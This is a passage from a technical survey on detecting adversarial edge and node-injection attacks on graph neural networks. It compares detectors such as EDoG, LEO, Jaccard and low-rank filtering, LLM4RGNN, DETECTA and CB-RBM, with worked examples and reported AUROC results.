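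A third assumption is that the classifier stays fixed. Detectors that inspect activations compare them with normal activations, which change when the classifier is retrained. Even for images, moving a detector to a different network takes extra work. *GraphRectify* (2026), an image method despite its name, does this by using graphs to represent the networks' internal features. On graphs, the test nodes are often present during training, so the false links can influence what the model learns to treat as normal. But training can also help the defender. Wu and colleagues let a GCN learn the weight of each link in an attacked version of Cora-ML. They report the result for only one node, which the ordinary GCN had misclassified with 99.8% confidence and the GCN with learned weights classified correctly with 91.2% confidence.

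Finally, image detectors usually need a set of inputs that the defender knows are clean. Zhou and colleagues compare new images with such a set, while *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses one to choose a threshold that flags about 2% of clean images. A defender who has only the attacked graph can't reliably do either. If 10% of the graph's links are false and the threshold flags 5% of all links, the detector can catch at most half of the false ones.

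*EDoG* assumes the defender never sees the clean graph, so it trains on small samples of the altered one. If an attacker has added one link to Cora, a random sample of 100 links has less than a 2% chance of including it. But if the attacker has added 5% more links, fewer than 1% of such samples would contain none of them. EDoG therefore tries to filter out suspicious links before sampling, and adds a separate check for larger attacks.

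### What can be adapted

A second classifier trained to detect adversarial examples is fairly easy to adapt to graphs if it scores links or nodes instead of images. The defender can attack their own graph to produce labelled examples, as the purifier GOOD-AT does. The labels are less reliable than for images, because some of the links labelled clean may already be false. The detector may also learn to recognise only the kinds of attack that the defender generated.

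GNN-SVD, a defence that closely resembles principal component analysis, rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its strongest patterns. It purifies the graph but doesn't report which links are false. *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) applies a two-sample test to sets of nodes. Such tests work best when much of the set is altered. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on batches of 50 images, 20% of them adversarial, the MMD test from Gao and colleagues flagged only about 5% of batches, hardly more than when all the images were clean. Zhou and colleagues' combined test flagged 35%. At Metattack's usual budget, its false links make up less than 5% of a graph's links, although they affect a larger share of the nodes.

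A defender can adapt feature squeezing to graphs by removing links between dissimilar nodes and checking whether the prediction changes. Wu and colleagues remove such links, but to protect the classifier rather than to detect attacks. Dropout needs even less adaptation, since a defender can randomly switch off parts of a GNN or of the graph itself. The *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* method, for example, randomly deletes nodes and edges and takes a vote, though it does this to certify predictions.

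The toy example from the beginning shows how random deletion could reveal an attack. The node scores 0.2, its genuine neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4, and its two false neighbours score −1.0 each. Without the false links, the model always predicts class A, whichever links the defender removes. With the false links, the model predicts A in 6 of the 16 ways to keep or remove the four links, and B in the other 10. If each run gives its predicted class a probability of 1, $U$ rises from 0 to 0.47. But a paper that genuinely cites two papers from another field would get the same result if the scores were the same.

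## How can added edges be found?

Attackers mostly add edges between nodes that have little in common, so the simplest detectors compare the attributes of the two nodes an edge connects. This only works if genuine neighbours resemble each other, so a method that does well on a citation network can fail completely on a graph where they don't. Other detectors learn from the attacked graph which edges are normal.

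### Comparing attributes

Wu and colleagues measure how alike two papers are with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words the papers share by the number of different words they contain between them:

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the words in both papers, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that only $u$ or only $v$ contains. Suppose each paper has 20 words. If they share one word, they contain 39 different words between them, and the index is 1/39, or about 0.03. If they share eight, it is 8/32, or 0.25. Words that neither paper contains don't count, because a paper uses only a few of the thousands of words in the vocabulary, and counting the words missing from both would make nearly any two papers look alike.

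In one example, Nettack attacked a Cora-ML paper with three links. It deleted a link to a paper with an index of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the victim. Wu and colleagues explain this pattern by how a GCN combines neighbours. A false link brings in all of the other node's attributes. Changing one attribute alters only a single number, which the victim's neighbours can easily outweigh.

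Their filter goes through the graph once before training and removes every link with an index of zero. They tested it on 40 nodes in each of two citation networks, under four attacks. A GCN classified at most 5% of the attacked nodes correctly without the filter and 60% to 83% with it. On clean graphs, the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it added less than eight seconds to the running time.

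Those are good results for a classifier, but they don't measure how many false links the filter caught or how many genuine ones it removed. A limit of zero also lets through any false link between papers that share even one word. Raising the limit would catch more of these, but genuine links can score low too, as the one at 0.113 did.

Jo and colleagues report the missing detection scores for cosine similarity, a close relative of the Jaccard index. For the two 20-word papers, cosine similarity would be 1/20 or 8/20. Its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90 on three citation networks under five attacks. That is respectable for a method that requires no training, but the method needs attributes, which Wu and colleagues' third test graph, a network of political blogs, doesn't have.

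### Low-rank approximation

Low-rank filtering uses only the links. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, from strongest to weakest:

$$A=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T$$

The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. Keeping only the few strongest patterns gives an approximate matrix whose entries measure how well each link fits the overall structure.

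For example, a graph might contain two groups of four papers, with each paper linked to itself and to the rest of its group. Two patterns, one per group, describe this graph exactly. If an attacker adds one link between the groups, rebuilding the adjacency matrix from its two strongest patterns gives the false link a value of only 0.45, while the genuine links between papers get values from 0.98 to 1.01.

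In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on real graphs. As Metattack changed more links in Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, describing the matrix exactly took more patterns. They also point out that both low-rank and Jaccard filtering require the user to decide how much to remove without knowing how much the attacker added.

In Jo and colleagues' tests on citation networks, low-rank scoring had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.88 and was less reliable than cosine similarity. It can miss a false link that fits a strong pattern, and it may wrongly flag a genuine link between two research fields because that link fits no strong pattern.

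### How EDoG works

The detector in *EDoG*, whose first version dates from 2018, combines several methods to score how suspicious each link is, without knowledge of the attack.

1. **Link prediction.** A simple classifier learns to tell linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones in the attacked graph. It uses six numbers per pair, including the number of shared neighbours, the distance between the nodes and the similarity of their attributes. A link is suspicious if the classifier would not have expected it.
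2. **Filtering.** EDoG sets aside the half of the links that look most suspicious.
3. **Sampling.** It takes each node together with everything within two steps of it, which gives as many small graphs as there are nodes.
4. **Generation.** A neural network learns to rebuild these small graphs one link at a time. At each step, it estimates which unlinked pair should come next. Links that it rarely expects are suspicious. EDoG trains this network twice, once with the filter and once without.
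5. **Outlier test.** For both ends of each link, EDoG looks at the classes of the neighbouring nodes, such as how many different classes there are and how often the two most common ones occur. A one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around the bulk of the data, then scores how unusual the link is. Most true classes are unknown, so a GNN predicts them.
6. **Combination.** If the two ends of a link have more than six links in total, the final score is the average of the outlier score and the two generator scores. Otherwise, EDoG averages only the two generator scores.

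The sampling step relies on the union bound. The chance that a sample contains at least one of $m$ false links is no more than the sum of the chances for each:

$$P(\text{sample contains a false link})\le \sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i$$

Cora has 2,708 nodes, so it gives 2,708 samples. A false link that appears in 27 of them contaminates 1% of the samples, and five such links contaminate at most 5%. The paper reports that more than 99% of samples were clean when the attacker added one link, and more than 90% when the attacker added several or used Metattack.

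Far more samples are clean under Metattack than would be if its false links were spread evenly, which suggests that the attack concentrated them in a few parts of the graph.

Sampling doesn't reduce the share of false links in the training data, because each genuine link, like each false one, appears in only a few samples. It does give the generator many examples in which every link is genuine. This helps when there are few false links, but much less when most samples contain them.

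### Why several false links hide each other

A single false link often stands out against a node's other links. Several false links to the same class can make each other look normal, an effect that *EDoG* calls the collective power of malicious edges.

Suppose a paper on neural networks has three links, all to other papers on neural networks. If an attacker adds one link to a paper on genetics, the new link looks odd because none of the other three neighbours is about genetics. If the attacker instead adds three links to genetics papers, then for each added link, two of the paper's other five neighbours are also about genetics. A link predictor may therefore rate each of these links as more plausible than a single added link.

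Although the attack has made each link look more normal, the paper itself is now unusual because half its neighbours are about genetics and half are about neural networks. Most papers' neighbours are largely about one topic. The outlier test checks for this kind of mixture.

The two methods' scores on Cora show the effect. The attacker could add as many links to each victim as the victim already had, so victims with more links could receive more false ones.

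| Victim's original links | AUROC of link prediction | AUROC of outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 6–10 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 11–15 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| More than 15 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

For victims with more than 15 links, link prediction usually scored the false links as more normal than the genuine ones. The outlier test instead failed for victims with few links, because their neighborhoods are too small for a clear mixture to appear.

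EDoG's combined score loses much of this advantage. For victims with more than ten links, it reached only 0.62 to 0.64, while the outlier test alone reached 0.91. Two of the three scores it averages come from generators that the false links can skew. A rule that relied more on the outlier test at well-connected nodes might do better, but it would have to avoid flagging genuine papers that span two fields.

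### How well EDoG works

The abstract of *EDoG* reports an AUROC above 0.8 against four attacks when the attack type is unknown and around 0.85 when it is known. The detailed results for unknown attack types are less favourable, averaging 0.86, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.73 for the four attacks and 0.79 overall.

These averages also combine very different results from the three real graphs. Two are citation networks, and the third is a private company's network of transaction rules, in which a link means that two rules often apply together. The scores below average results across victims with different numbers of links.

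| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added link | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Several links at the victim | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Several links elsewhere | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Metattack | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

On the two public networks alone, the average is about 0.71. Against Metattack on CiteSeer, EDoG was hardly better than chance. The paper attributes the good results on the company's network to the network's density, since more links give the detector more information. Other researchers can't check this explanation on the same data.

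A defender can reach the score of around 0.85 only by knowing the attack type and, for attacks directly on a victim, whether the victim has few or many links, and then using the component that works best for that case. The score shows how well the individual components can do, but a defender who is still looking for an attack would rarely know this much.

A much simpler method, the Katz index, came close to EDoG in three of the four cases. It counts the routes between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones. Its averages were 0.85, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.70, so EDoG's only large gain was against attacks that add several links to one victim.

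All these figures come from few attacks. For each real graph, the researchers used 10 victims for the single-link attack, 20 for direct attacks with several links and 6 for indirect ones. They included only victims whose classification the attack changed. The single-link attack gives only ten false links per graph, so one or two unusual cases can move its AUROC noticeably.

The researchers also added between 1 and 16 random links to Cora and CiteSeer. A random link is not an attack, so they hoped EDoG would not rate these as suspicious. In some cases it didn't, but it rated a single random link in Cora as more suspicious than about 90% of the other links. In a live network, new and unusual but genuine links could therefore cause false alarms.

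They also tested an attacker who knew how EDoG works. This attacker first ran EDoG on the clean graph and then used only links whose suspicion scores were in the lowest quarter. In most cases, this restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half, but the test doesn't show how many of the remaining attacks EDoG would catch. The attacker also worked from a fixed list of low-scoring links and did not search for the combination that would best fool the detector.

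### How LEO learns from an attacked graph

LEO, the edge scorer behind the HideNSeek measure, also trains on the attacked graph. Jo and colleagues give each pair of nodes a score for how genuine a link between them would look:

$$f(u,v)=\sum_{m=1}^{3}a_m(u,v)\,s_m(u,v)$$

The three scores $s_m$ come from different modules:

- an ordinary GNN, which uses the attacked graph as it is;
- a GNN that first infers its own graph of relationships and passes information along those links instead;
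- a direct comparison of the two nodes, such as cosine similarity.

The weights $a_m$ add up to 1 and vary from pair to pair. If the modules give a link scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the final score is 0.44. The score can therefore depend mostly on attributes for one link and mostly on structure for another. The second module matters because the ordinary GNN passes information along the false links that LEO is meant to detect. In tests with different combinations of modules, all three improved the result.

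LEO treats every existing link as a genuine example and uses an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked node pairs as counterexamples. Because some existing links are false, it drops the lowest-scoring links from each round of training.

Suppose a graph has 100 genuine links and 10 false ones, and LEO trains on the top 80%. If 7 of the 22 links it leaves out are false, the share of false links in the training data falls from 9% to about 3%. The next round then starts from a better model, which should make the remaining false links easier to recognise. However, LEO may also drop genuine but unusual links, learn nothing from them and keep scoring them as false.

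LEO samples its counterexamples at random from the unlinked pairs and doesn't filter them. The attacker may have deleted a genuine link between some of these pairs, but there are so few of them among millions of unlinked pairs that random sampling rarely picks one.

LEO ranked first in 23 of 28 comparisons with eleven other scorers. The tests used six graphs and five attacks (random additions, DICE, PGD, Structack and Metattack) at an attack rate of 10%. Against Metattack, LEO scored 0.89 on both Cora and CiteSeer, 0.86 on Cora-ML, 0.96 on Chameleon and 0.97 on Squirrel. These scores are considerably higher than EDoG's on the two citation networks both papers use, but the papers differ in attack rate and in how they carried out the attacks, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

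Three of the five comparisons that LEO lost involved the PGD attack. PGD is also the most useful attack for comparing detectors across graphs, because there are PGD results for all six graphs.

### When linked nodes are not alike

The graphs in this table are in order of homophily, and all the scores are for PGD.

| Graph | Homophily | Cosine similarity | Low-rank | Degree model | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
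| LastFMAsia | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Cora-ML | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Squirrel | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Cosine similarity works on the four homophilous graphs but falls to about chance on the other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, which consist of links between Wikipedia pages. Linked pages in these two graphs are hardly more alike than random pairs, so no similarity threshold can separate genuine links from false ones. PGD choosing especially similar pages does not explain the failure, because cosine similarity scored only 0.56 on Chameleon and 0.49 on Squirrel even when Jo and colleagues added links at random.

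A defender can check for this by comparing the similarity of linked pairs with that of random unlinked pairs. If the two hardly differ, a Jaccard or cosine filter would remove links almost at random. The check doesn't require the clean graph, because a few percent of false links would not change the comparison much.

Node degrees are more useful for finding added edges in the Wikipedia graphs than in Cora. Even against random links, the degree model scored 0.85 on Chameleon and 0.89 on Squirrel, compared with 0.67 on Cora. This is probably because genuine links in the Wikipedia graphs often involve very well-connected pages, while a random link usually joins two ordinary ones. Squirrel averages about 42 links per node and Cora about 4, so degrees can vary more in Squirrel.

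But degrees can also mislead. On LastFMAsia, the degree model and the low-rank method scored 0.81 and 0.84 against random links, but far below chance against PGD. The attack may have added links around well-connected users, where genuine links are common. If so, the added links would also have formed a strong pattern of their own, which a low-rank approximation would keep.

LEO did not fail badly on any of these graphs, which is a good reason to prefer it when a defender knows little about the graph or the attack. Simpler methods were more accurate in some cases but much worse in others, and such a defender can't tell which case applies.

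### Purifiers and the links they remove

A purifier has to choose which links to delete, so it needs the same kind of score as a detector. *TopFeaRe* ranks links by a mix of attribute similarity and shared surroundings, and removes the lowest-ranked first. It restores a link if removing it lowers a measure of how well the two nodes connect to the graph. With Metattack at 25% on Cora-ML, accuracy was 79%, compared with 63% for low-rank filtering and 59% for Jaccard filtering. These figures don't measure how many of the removed links the attack had added.

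Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, score a link by how much its removal changes the difficulty of the classification task. Their measure of difficulty is

$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2}{N}\,y^T H^{-1}y$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $H$ records how similar the nodes are after each has combined its attributes with its neighbours', and $y$ contains provisional labels from a clustering program. The value is high when similar nodes have different labels. For two nodes with a similarity of 0.4, on a scale where a node's similarity to itself is 0.5, it is 2.2 if their labels are both 1, and 20 if they are 1 and −1. A false link between classes makes nodes with different labels more alike, so it should increase the difficulty.

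Jia and colleagues found that scores were mostly near zero on clean graphs, and that Metattack produced many more high scores. This supports the idea, but the score ignores the direction of the change, so a genuine link that makes the task much easier can score as high as a false link that makes it much harder.

One experiment removed the 75% of links with the highest scores from an attacked version of PubMed. The main experiments use an attack budget of 25%. If the same budget applied here, false links would make up at most a fifth of the attacked graph, so even if all of them were removed, nearly three quarters of the removed links would have been genuine. The GCN's accuracy still held steady or improved as high-scoring links were removed, so the method succeeded in protecting the classifier. But a list made up mostly of false alarms would be of little use to an investigator who wants to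 know what the attacker did.

### Language models as judges

Word counts can miss that two papers are on the same subject, because a paper about "perceptrons" and one about "neural networks" may share few words. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) therefore compares numerical summaries of the texts, produced by a language model, and removes links between texts whose summaries have a cosine similarity below a preset threshold. It reports that older text representations give only limited protection when used this way.

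In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present LLM4RGNN, which instead has a language model read both texts and judge the link.

1. The researchers attack a clean citation network with three known attacks, which gives them examples of false and genuine links.
2. GPT-4 reads the texts of each linked pair, writes a short analysis and rates their relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant).
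3. The researchers discard false links rated 4 or higher and genuine links rated 3 or lower.
4. They train a smaller model, such as Mistral-7B, on the remaining ratings and analyses.
5. The smaller model rates every link in a new graph, and LLM4RGNN removes those with low ratings.
6. Another model looks for missing links to add, in case the attacker deleted some.

Using a smaller, trained model keeps the cost down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that querying GPT-4 about every possible pair in PubMed would cost about $9.7 million. The smaller model takes about 0.7 seconds per link and only has to check existing links.

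Unlike most work on purification, the paper reports the share of false links that the method removed. It gives this share for Metattack at rates of 5% to 20% and for DICE at rates of 10% to 40%.

| Graph | Metattack | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89–90% | 86–89% |
| CiteSeer | 86–89% | 91–94% |
| PubMed | 57–63% | 51–54% |
| OGBN-Arxiv (research papers) | about 96% | 96–97% |
| OGBN-Products (products in a shop) | 65–70% | 94–95% |

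The average is 82.4%. Zhang and colleagues note that the model did best on OGBN-Arxiv, which resembles its training data. PubMed is harder, perhaps because the training data contained no medical papers. The PubMed papers are also all about diabetes, so even papers from different classes can seem relevant to each other.

The judging model's training matters more than its size. Metattack at 20% added 1,053 false links to Cora. GPT-4 missed 90 of them, the trained Mistral-7B missed 102, and the older GPT-3.5 missed 186. These models are all several generations old, and current ones may well judge relevance better.

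However, the paper gives no false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold also removes useful links, but they don't count them. A judge that removed every link between different topics would catch most of Metattack's additions but also delete many genuine citations. The classifier's accuracy is even less informative about false positives because LLM4RGNN later adds links. On Cora, it added between about 5,900 and 9,900, more than the original graph contains.

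The third step of the method may add to the problem. The researchers discarded false links that GPT-4 considered relevant, so the smaller model never learned from the most convincing ones. It also never saw genuine links that looked irrelevant. Training on clear cases is a reasonable way to teach a model to judge relevance, but it leaves out the cases where relevance is a poor guide to tampering.

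Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with an attacker who had access to the trained model and used only false links that the model rated 4 or higher. On PubMed, these links did little damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered an unprotected GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 81.5%, while ordinary Metattack lowered it to 67.5%. With LLM4RGNN, accuracy was 84.8%, even though the method had failed to remove the links.

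The attacker's need to choose plausible links therefore helps protect a classifier, but detection fails almost completely in the same test because the judge accepts the false links as genuine. Judging links by their content is limited because a false citation between two closely related papers can look exactly like a real one.

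## How can attacked or injected nodes be found?

False links that make each other look plausible still leave the victim node with an unusual mix of neighbours, and EDoG's outlier test looks for that mix. Most detectors of victim nodes measure similar disagreement in a node's neighbourhood. An injected node had no neighbourhood before the attack, so a detector has to check how well it fits in with the nodes around it.

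### Disagreement among neighbours

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, measure disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares two lists of class probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The result is zero if the lists are identical, and large if $q$ gives a low probability to a class that is likely under $p$. A trained GCN supplies the probabilities $p_i$ for each node $i$. If $N(i)$ is the set of the node's neighbours and $n$ is their number, the two statistics are

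$$\text{prox}_1(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in N(i)}D(p_i\,\|\,p_j),\qquad \text{prox}_2(i)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\ \sum_{k\in N(i)}D(p_j\,\|\,p_k)$$

The first compares the node with its neighbours, and the second compares the neighbours with each other.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a node has three neighbours. An attacker removes two of the node's links and adds two links to nodes in class B.

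| | Node's probability of A | Neighbours' probabilities of A | $\text{prox}_1$ | $\text{prox}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| After | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.17 |

Both statistics grow more than fifteenfold. Most of the increase comes from the one remaining genuine neighbour, because it disagrees with the node and with both false neighbours. If no genuine neighbours remained, the false ones would agree with each other and $\text{prox}_2$ would fall to zero. $\text{prox}_2$ also can't score a node with only one neighbour, because there is no pair of neighbours to compare.

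Zhang and colleagues calculate both statistics for unaltered nodes, take logarithms and fit a normal distribution to each. They set each threshold so that the share of the fitted distribution above it equals the desired false positive rate. For example, if the logarithm of $\text{prox}_2$ averages −2 among clean nodes, with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is −2 + 1.645 = −0.355, or a $\text{prox}_2$ of about 0.70. The node in the earlier example was far below this threshold before the attack and is well above it afterwards. The detector flags a node if either statistic is too high, so two tests with a 5% false positive rate each can together flag up to 10% of clean nodes.

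Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Nettack, with 40 victims per graph. With false alarms below 15%, it caught 79.5% of the victims on Cora, 88.5% on CiteSeer and 77.5% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs. The second statistic worked better than the first. They suspect that Nettack is fairly easy to detect because its own test of unnoticeability covers the whole graph but not the victim's immediate surroundings.

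The results on Metattack were weaker. The first statistic had an AUROC of 0.65 on Cora and 0.61 on CiteSeer, and the second had 0.72 and 0.73. Metattack spreads its changes over many nodes, so a typical victim probably has fewer false neighbours and is harder to detect. Metattack also damages the GCN's training, and the detector relies on that GCN's predictions.

### Testing a group of nodes

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues, a larger team that included all three authors of the 2019 paper, proposed a new test for single nodes and another for groups. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, describe the single-node test as based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two lists of probabilities, this compares each with their average $m$:

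$$JS(p,q)=\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)$$

The KL divergence has no upper limit, so one neighbour with a very confident prediction can dominate the average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If two neighbours give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.76 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.37. At 0.999 and 0.001, the KL divergence rises to 6.9 but the Jensen-Shannon divergence only to 0.69.

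The group test uses maximum mean discrepancy, as the image tests do, to check whether an attacker has corrupted a given set of nodes. It can combine many weak signs of tampering. If an attack raises each victim's suspicion score by half a standard deviation, a test on one node would catch about 13% of victims at a 5% false-alarm rate. At the same rate, a test on the average score of 50 victims would detect the attack about 97% of the time if their scores were independent. Real nodes influence each other's predictions, so the gain would usually be smaller.

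The defender has to choose a set of nodes first and, as with images, learns only that something in the set is wrong. This is less of a problem when an investigator already has a group to check, such as transactions that passed through the same service. Zhang and colleagues applied their detection method to a real Bitcoin transaction network to show how it could be used in practice.

### Measuring how neighbours split

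Xu and colleagues start from the same observation, that a victim's genuine neighbours move its prediction towards the old class while the false ones move it towards another. They argue that a GCN's predictions partly hide this split because each one already combines information from a node and its surroundings. Their detector, DETECTA, therefore uses the nodes' own attributes.

1. Train a simplified GCN on the attacked graph.
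2. For each neighbour of the node under examination, use the GCN's learned weights to predict class probabilities from the neighbour's attributes alone.
3. Take ten random walks of three steps from that neighbour, favouring nodes that support its predicted class. Add the probabilities of the nodes along the way, multiplied by 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and average over the walks.
4. Find the direction in which the neighbours' totals vary most, and use the variance in that direction as the suspicion score.

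If $R_v$ contains one row of totals for each neighbour of node $v$, the score is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix:

$$s(v)=\lambda_1\big(\operatorname{cov}(R_v)\big)$$

Without the random walks, the score in the three-neighbour example rises from 0.02 to 0.43. With only two classes, all the variation lies in one direction anyway. With seven classes, genuine neighbours may disagree in many directions, while an attack that pushes a node towards one class should add variation mostly in one direction. The random walks make the neighbours' totals less dependent on the words of a single paper. On CiteSeer under Nettack, they raised the AUROC from about 0.83 to 0.88.

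Xu and colleagues tried a second score, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how similar each pair of neighbours is. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four citation networks (Cora, Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed). FGA and IG-JSMA use the model's gradients to attack a single victim. This FGA is unrelated to the text attack of the same name.

| Attack | KL test (2019) | Jensen-Shannon test (2021) | Variance score | Similarity score |
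|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FGA | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Metattack | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nettack, changes only at other nodes | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The variance score improves on the older tests most against Metattack, where those tests had been weak. None of the methods does well in the last row, where the attacker leaves the victim's own links alone. The victim's immediate neighbours are then still the genuine ones, so there is little disagreement to measure.

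General detectors of unusual nodes did much worse. Amen, for example, checks whether a node's attributes fit its links. It scored between 0.23 and 0.39 against Metattack, so it usually ranked victims as more normal than untouched nodes.

The similarity score is harder to interpret than the variance score. With the published settings, every entry in the similarity matrix lies between 0.84 and 1, however much the neighbours disagree. A node with ten neighbours therefore scores between about 8.6 and 10, and always outscores a node with eight. If the software follows the printed formula, the score mainly reflects how many neighbours a node has. This may be why it works well against Nettack and FGA, which could double a victim's number of links. Xu and colleagues report that it works best on victims with many neighbours, though they give a different reason. Their comparison doesn't include a detector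 that only counts links, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the method contributes.

The variance score doesn't have this problem, but all four test graphs are citation networks, in which neighbours usually share a class. In a graph where they usually don't, untouched nodes would also have neighbours from different classes.

### Labels and structural clues

Besides disagreement among neighbours, another sign of an attack is a node whose recorded label doesn't fit its place in the graph. *GraphSAC* (Ioannidis, Berberidis and Giannakis, 2019) looks for such nodes by repeatedly drawing a small random set of nodes and using only their labels to predict everyone else's. It keeps the predictions from a draw if at least half match the recorded labels. After 50 draws, it averages the predictions it kept and flags the nodes whose recorded labels seem least likely.

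Small sets help because many of them contain no attacked nodes. If 10 of Cora's 2,708 nodes are under attack, a random set of 100 nodes contains none of them about 69% of the time. With 100 attacked nodes, this falls to about 2%, and the method then depends on most sets containing only a few attacked nodes.

GraphSAC's AUROC against link changes made with Nettack's method was 0.75 on CiteSeer, 0.80 on Cora, 0.82 on PubMed and 0.98 on Polblogs. Each figure comes from only ten victims, so a single victim can change it by up to 0.1. GraphSAC also needs a recorded label for every node it scores, but in ordinary node classification most labels are unknown.

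*DeepInsight* needs neither class labels nor node attributes. It describes each node by 17 structural measures, such as its degree, clustering coefficient and how many shortest paths run through it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to separate attacked nodes from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.91 for Nettack and 0.92 to 0.97 for Metattack. Using only the four most informative measures lowered these scores by less than 0.02. On the three citation networks, degree was among the top four for Nettack, which fits the suspicion that counting links accounts for some of DETECTA's success.

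The forest trains on labelled examples of the same attack it later has to detect, which most defenders don't have. The researchers also included only attacks that succeeded, which probably leave clearer traces. The choice of attack matters a lot too. The forest detected a third attack, GradArgmax, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but GradArgmax could only delete links. On the citation networks it left most of the nodes it attacked with no links, so a detector would need far fewer than 17 measurements to notice the change.

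The forest could also distinguish the three attacks from one another, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98. This could help an investigator decide where to look next, provided the forest was trained on that attack.

### Injected nodes and their surroundings

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* that ordinary anomaly detectors identify 91% to 98% of the nodes injected by a standard attack, but that injected nodes are harder to find when they resemble normal ones.

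In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) present a more recent detector, CB-RBM, which measures how well a node's attributes fit its context, meaning the average attributes of its neighbours. They reason that an attacker can choose a fake account's attributes and links, but not the attributes of the existing accounts around it. Legitimate users also tend to develop patterns that fit those of the people they deal with, and a new fake account has no such history.

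A node can fit in with its neighbours without being similar to them. For example, if wallets that send many payments usually deal with wallets that send few, a difference in this attribute is normal. CB-RBM therefore checks, for each attribute, whether nodes and their neighbours tend to vary in the same direction. If they vary in opposite directions, it reverses the sign of that attribute in the context. Cosine filters for false edges don't make this correction.

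The score comes from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of hidden units that learns to assign low "free energy" to data like its training data. Bayram and Cordy measure how much the context lowers the free energy of a node with attributes $x$ and context $c$:

$$CB(x,c)=\sum_{j}\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{a_j+g_j}\big)-\ln\big(1+e^{a_j}\big)\Big]$$

For hidden unit $j$, the number $a_j$ measures how strongly the node's attributes activate it, and $g_j$ how strongly the context does. A learned gate can shrink $g_j$ when the context doesn't look like one from the training data. A unit contributes a lot only if both numbers are high enough:

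| Activation from attributes, $a_j$ | Activation from context, $g_j$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 2 | 0.26 |

A low total score is suspicious. In one Ethereum example, a typical legitimate wallet scored 1,046 and an injected one scored 28. The detector learns only from nodes presumed legitimate, such as old accounts that nobody has reported. It flags nodes that score below a threshold, which is set so that it would flag 5% of the presumed legitimate nodes in a separate sample.

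### What the guarantee assumes

Bayram and Cordy prove that legitimate nodes score higher on average than injected ones under five assumptions:

1. Legitimate nodes' attributes correlate positively with their context, after any sign changes. The average cosine was 0.30 on the Ethereum graph and 0.68 on Reddit.
2. Some hidden units respond positively to both the attributes and the context of legitimate nodes reasonably often. After training, 38% of the units did so on Ethereum and 95% on Reddit.
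3. Attributes and contexts have bounded average size.
4. The attacker's context can activate the hidden units only to a limited degree.
5. For legitimate nodes, the contributions from the units in the second assumption outweigh all negative contributions by a fixed margin.

If the limit in the fourth assumption is also far enough below the margin in the fifth, the gap between the two average scores grows at least in proportion to the number of hidden units.

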